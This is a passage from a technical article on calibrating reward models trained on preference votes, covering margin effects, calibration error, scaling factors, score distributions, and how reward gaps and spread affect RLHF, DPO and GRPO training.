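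A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its average gap on correctly ranked pairs. If the correct-pair averages were 15 for the plain model and 2 for the ordinal one, the errors would be about a quarter of a typical gap for both models. It would be better still to fit one scaling factor per model on held-out votes and then use it to convert the gaps to probabilities.

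The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so the fall from 433 to 282 is the more reliable result. The counts are still a little puzzling, because the ordinal model averaged 84.3% over RewardBench's four categories. That accuracy across all 2,985 tasks would mean about 470 errors, more than either reported count. Unequal category sizes could explain some of the difference, and the error analysis may have used another checkpoint or a subset of the tasks.

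### Implied probabilities and people's votes

Calibration is the check that a margin is most likely to fail. The developer takes pairs on which several people voted, converts each gap g into the implied share σ(g), sorts the pairs into bins by implied share, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of votes. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average implied share|.

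*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, counts every pair in both orders. Otherwise a test set that always lists the winner first would have an observed share of 100% in every bin.

The table applies the check to a model trained with a margin of 1 on every vote. Each gap minimises the loss for its level of agreement. The last column gives the chance that the majority of three random voters prefers the response.

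| Share preferring the response | Gap with m = 1 | Implied share | Gap × 0.617 | Implied share after scaling | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 68% | 0.45 | 61% | 65% |
| 75% | 1.78 | 86% | 1.10 | 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 3.10 | 96% | 1.91 | 87% | 97% |

With equal numbers of pairs at each level, the calibration error is 7.9 percentage points. Multiplying every gap by 0.617 reduces it to 1.3 points, so a single scaling factor corrects most of the distortion from a constant margin. Some error remains because the three rows would need factors of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.71. A single factor works less well for larger margins. With m = 3, the factor that corrects the middle row is 0.297, and the three implied shares become 67%, 75% and 82%.

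Many datasets record only the majority's choice, which favours the more popular response more often than individual votes do. When the test data record the majority of three voters, as in the last column, the unscaled gaps look almost perfectly calibrated, and a model that predicts the true shares looks underconfident. To check calibration, a developer needs the individual votes, or one randomly chosen person's vote on each pair.

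One vote per pair is enough to test calibration on average, but several votes per pair can reveal errors that the average hides. A bin with an implied share of 75% passes the test if people unanimously agree with the predicted preference on half of its pairs and split evenly on the other half, even though the prediction is wrong for every pair. Five votes per pair would reveal the two groups, although five votes give only a rough estimate of the share for any single pair.

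To find the scaling factor, developers can choose the value that makes a separate set of votes most probable. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models by ordinal regression on real conversations with users, fits a factor a and a shift b in

implied share = σ(a × gap + b).

Platt scaling converts the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first is better, σ(a × gap + b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are fitted to labelled pairs. When fitted on half of the pairs in a section of RM-Bench, it gave a calibration error below 3% on the other half. For comparing two responses, b should be zero so that the two probabilities add up to 100%. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, a gap of 1 would give the higher-scoring response a probability of 77% and the other 31%, a total of 108%.

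### Why one factor can't correct margins that differ by pair

Suppose that 75% of people prefer the winner in each of two pairs, and that every vote is marked "slightly better" (a margin of 1) on the first pair and "significantly better" (a margin of 3) on the second. The reward gaps that minimise the loss are 1.78 and 3.70. To recover the 75% share, the first gap must be multiplied by 0.617 and the second by 0.297. The best single factor for both pairs is about 0.37, which gives implied shares of 66% and 79%.

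Different margins can also reverse the order of the gaps. If 90% of people prefer the winner in a third pair, and every vote says "slightly better", its gap is 3.10. That is smaller than the 3.70 of the pair with 75% agreement, and multiplying both gaps by the same positive factor can't change their order. This may suit a developer who wants the gaps to reflect strength of preference, but the gaps then no longer measure agreement, and σ(g) isn't a probability that anyone can check against votes.

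Using a separate factor for each strength label would correct the training pairs, but it wouldn't help when the reward model scores new responses, because those have no strength labels. Histogram binning, which *How Humans Help LLMs* uses to calibrate open reward models, has the same problem, since it assigns one observed share to all pairs with similar gaps. It also corrects only the probability for each pair. Reinforcement learning needs rewards for single responses, and the corrected probabilities may not correspond to any set of such rewards.

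The remedy is to run the calibration check separately for each strength level. If the points for "slightly better" and "significantly better" pairs fall on one curve, a single factor is enough. If they form two curves, the developer has to change the margins and retrain.

### What studies of reward-model calibration have found

In recent measurements, reward models trained without margins were fairly well calibrated. *RewardUQ* trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, tested them on RewardBench, and found calibration errors below 0.1 (10 percentage points) for all its methods. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50% and were slightly overconfident about the rest. The low errors were partly due to selection, because the researchers had first discarded settings with an error above 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation data. These tests don't measure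 agreement among people, since each pair on RewardBench has one correct answer.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four responses and only one is right. They converted the scores into the probability that each response is the best:

exp(r) / (sum of exp(r) over the four responses).

By this formula, a response that scores 1.10 higher than three equally scored alternatives has a probability of 50%, and one that scores 1.78 higher has a probability of 66%, so a margin also inflates confidence in choices among several responses. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in the last two can ruin a whole answer,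 which makes confidence a worse guide to correctness.

They also prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer rankings. In one example, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model assigns a probability of one third to each of two opposite orders and one twelfth to each of the others. Every pairwise prediction is 50%, which is correct. Yet the model gives two of the items a 42% chance of being best and the third only 17%, when the true chance is 33% for each. A developer who plans to select the best of several responses should therefore check the calibration of the model's predictions about which response is best.

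Accuracy and calibration also improved together in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* when labels of good, normal or bad were added to the 32-billion-parameter model's training. In a calibration test on RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 90.9% and its calibration error fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The paper computed that error on the three quality levels, not on preference probabilities, so the model improved on the task that the added labels had trained it to do.

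A reward model can be calibrated overall and still favour particular chatbots. *CHARM: Calibrating Reward Models With Chatbot Arena Scores* (2025), a separate work from the role-play method of almost the same name, uses reward scores to estimate how often one chatbot's answers would beat another's. It then compares these win rates with those implied by Chatbot Arena's public votes. Some chatbots did better with the reward model than with the public. A single scaling factor can't remove this bias, because the bias raises the scores of some responses and not others. The paper's correction used answers from only two chatbots, but it also improved the reward model's agreement with people about other chatbots' answers.

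### The distribution of scores

The last check needs no labels. The developer samples many responses to each prompt, scores them and subtracts the prompt's average score, because training doesn't determine how rewards for different prompts compare. Two separate clusters in the resulting scores, like those that margins produced in Llama 2's reward model, indicate that the model has pushed scores towards "good" or "bad" and lost detail in between. A long tail suggests that a few responses have rewards far more extreme than the votes support. If the subtraction removes nearly all the variation, the model hardly distinguishes between responses to the same prompt, which it will have to compare during training.

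*InfAlign* (2024) ran a version of this check on a reward model trained with Anthropic's helpfulness data. It scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted every score against its rank among the 100. For most prompts the points were far from a straight line, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt. The paper calls this miscalibration, but it uses the word in a different sense from this section. Accurate Bradley–Terry rewards can fail the straight-line test. For example, if 99 responses are equally good and one is terrible, the rewards should bunch together with one outlier. The variation between prompts still matters, because it means that the same difference in reward can separate neighbouring responses for one prompt and the best from the worst for another.

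### When the size of a gap matters

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, so a constant margin does no harm there as long as it leaves the order intact.

In reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model, the best model multiplies the reference model's odds of the winner against the loser by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. The table gives this factor at β = 0.5 for the gaps in the calibration example.

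| Share preferring the winner | No margin | m = 1 | m = 1, gaps × 0.617 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 9 | 35 | 9 |
| 90% | 81 | 491 | 46 |

At 75% agreement, the margin raises the factor from 9 to 35. Scaling the gaps by 0.617 brings it back to 9, as does raising β from 0.5 to 0.81. At 90% agreement, the scaled gap implies a share of 87%, which is three points too low, but the factor is 46 instead of 81. Small errors in probability near 100% correspond to large errors in odds, so the trained model can have the wrong factor even when the calibration error is low.

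DPO has no later stage at which to rescale the rewards. When its implicit gap is 1.78 at β = 0.5, the language model's ratio of winner probability to loser probability is already 35 times the reference model's. A developer who finds the gaps too wide has to retrain with a smaller offset or stop training earlier.

Some reinforcement learning methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), standardise rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt. They subtract the group's mean and usually divide by its standard deviation.

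| Group | Rewards | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Five times larger | 0, 5, 10, 15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Nearly equal | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Two clusters | 0, 0.2, 2.8, 3 | −1.07, −0.93, 0.93, 1.07 |

Standardising the rewards within each group removes their scale, including any inflation that a constant factor would have corrected. It preserves their relative spacing, so rewards that fall into two clusters still do, and the best response still earns little more than the second best. But it also erases the distinction between a group with large differences in quality and one with trivial differences. If the developer introduced margins to teach the model that distinction, standardising discards much of that information.

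### Reward spread and the speed of training

Wide gaps have one advantage, which is that they can make reinforcement learning faster. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the rewards of a language model's responses vary little, however accurately the reward model ranks them. A simple version of the argument starts from the gradient of the average reward, which is the average of

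(reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(y | x).

The length of this average is at most the reward's standard deviation times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π. If all the rewards lie within 0.01 of one another, their standard deviation is tiny and training barely changes the model, even if the rewards rank every response correctly.

If the language model produces only two responses, one of them with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p) × gap². When both are equally likely, widening the gap between their rewards from 1.10 to 1.78 raises the variance from 0.30 to 0.79. This could be one reason a margin sometimes improves the final chat model without improving the ranking much. However, a developer can get the same increase without a margin by multiplying the rewards by 1.62, so a benefit that comes from scale alone is not evidence that the margin is a good measure of preference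 strength.

The variance also depends on the language model. If the model produces one of the two responses 99% of the time, a gap of 1.10 gives a variance of only 0.012. The paper accordingly finds that a reward model that works well for one language model can work poorly for another, and that a more accurate reward model isn't always better for training. Benchmarks that rank reward models by accuracy alone, without reference to a particular language model, can't detect either problem. Developers should therefore measure the spread on responses from the model they are about to train, and again as training changes those responses. Standardising within groups compensates for a small spread, but can't help when all the responses in a group have the same reward.
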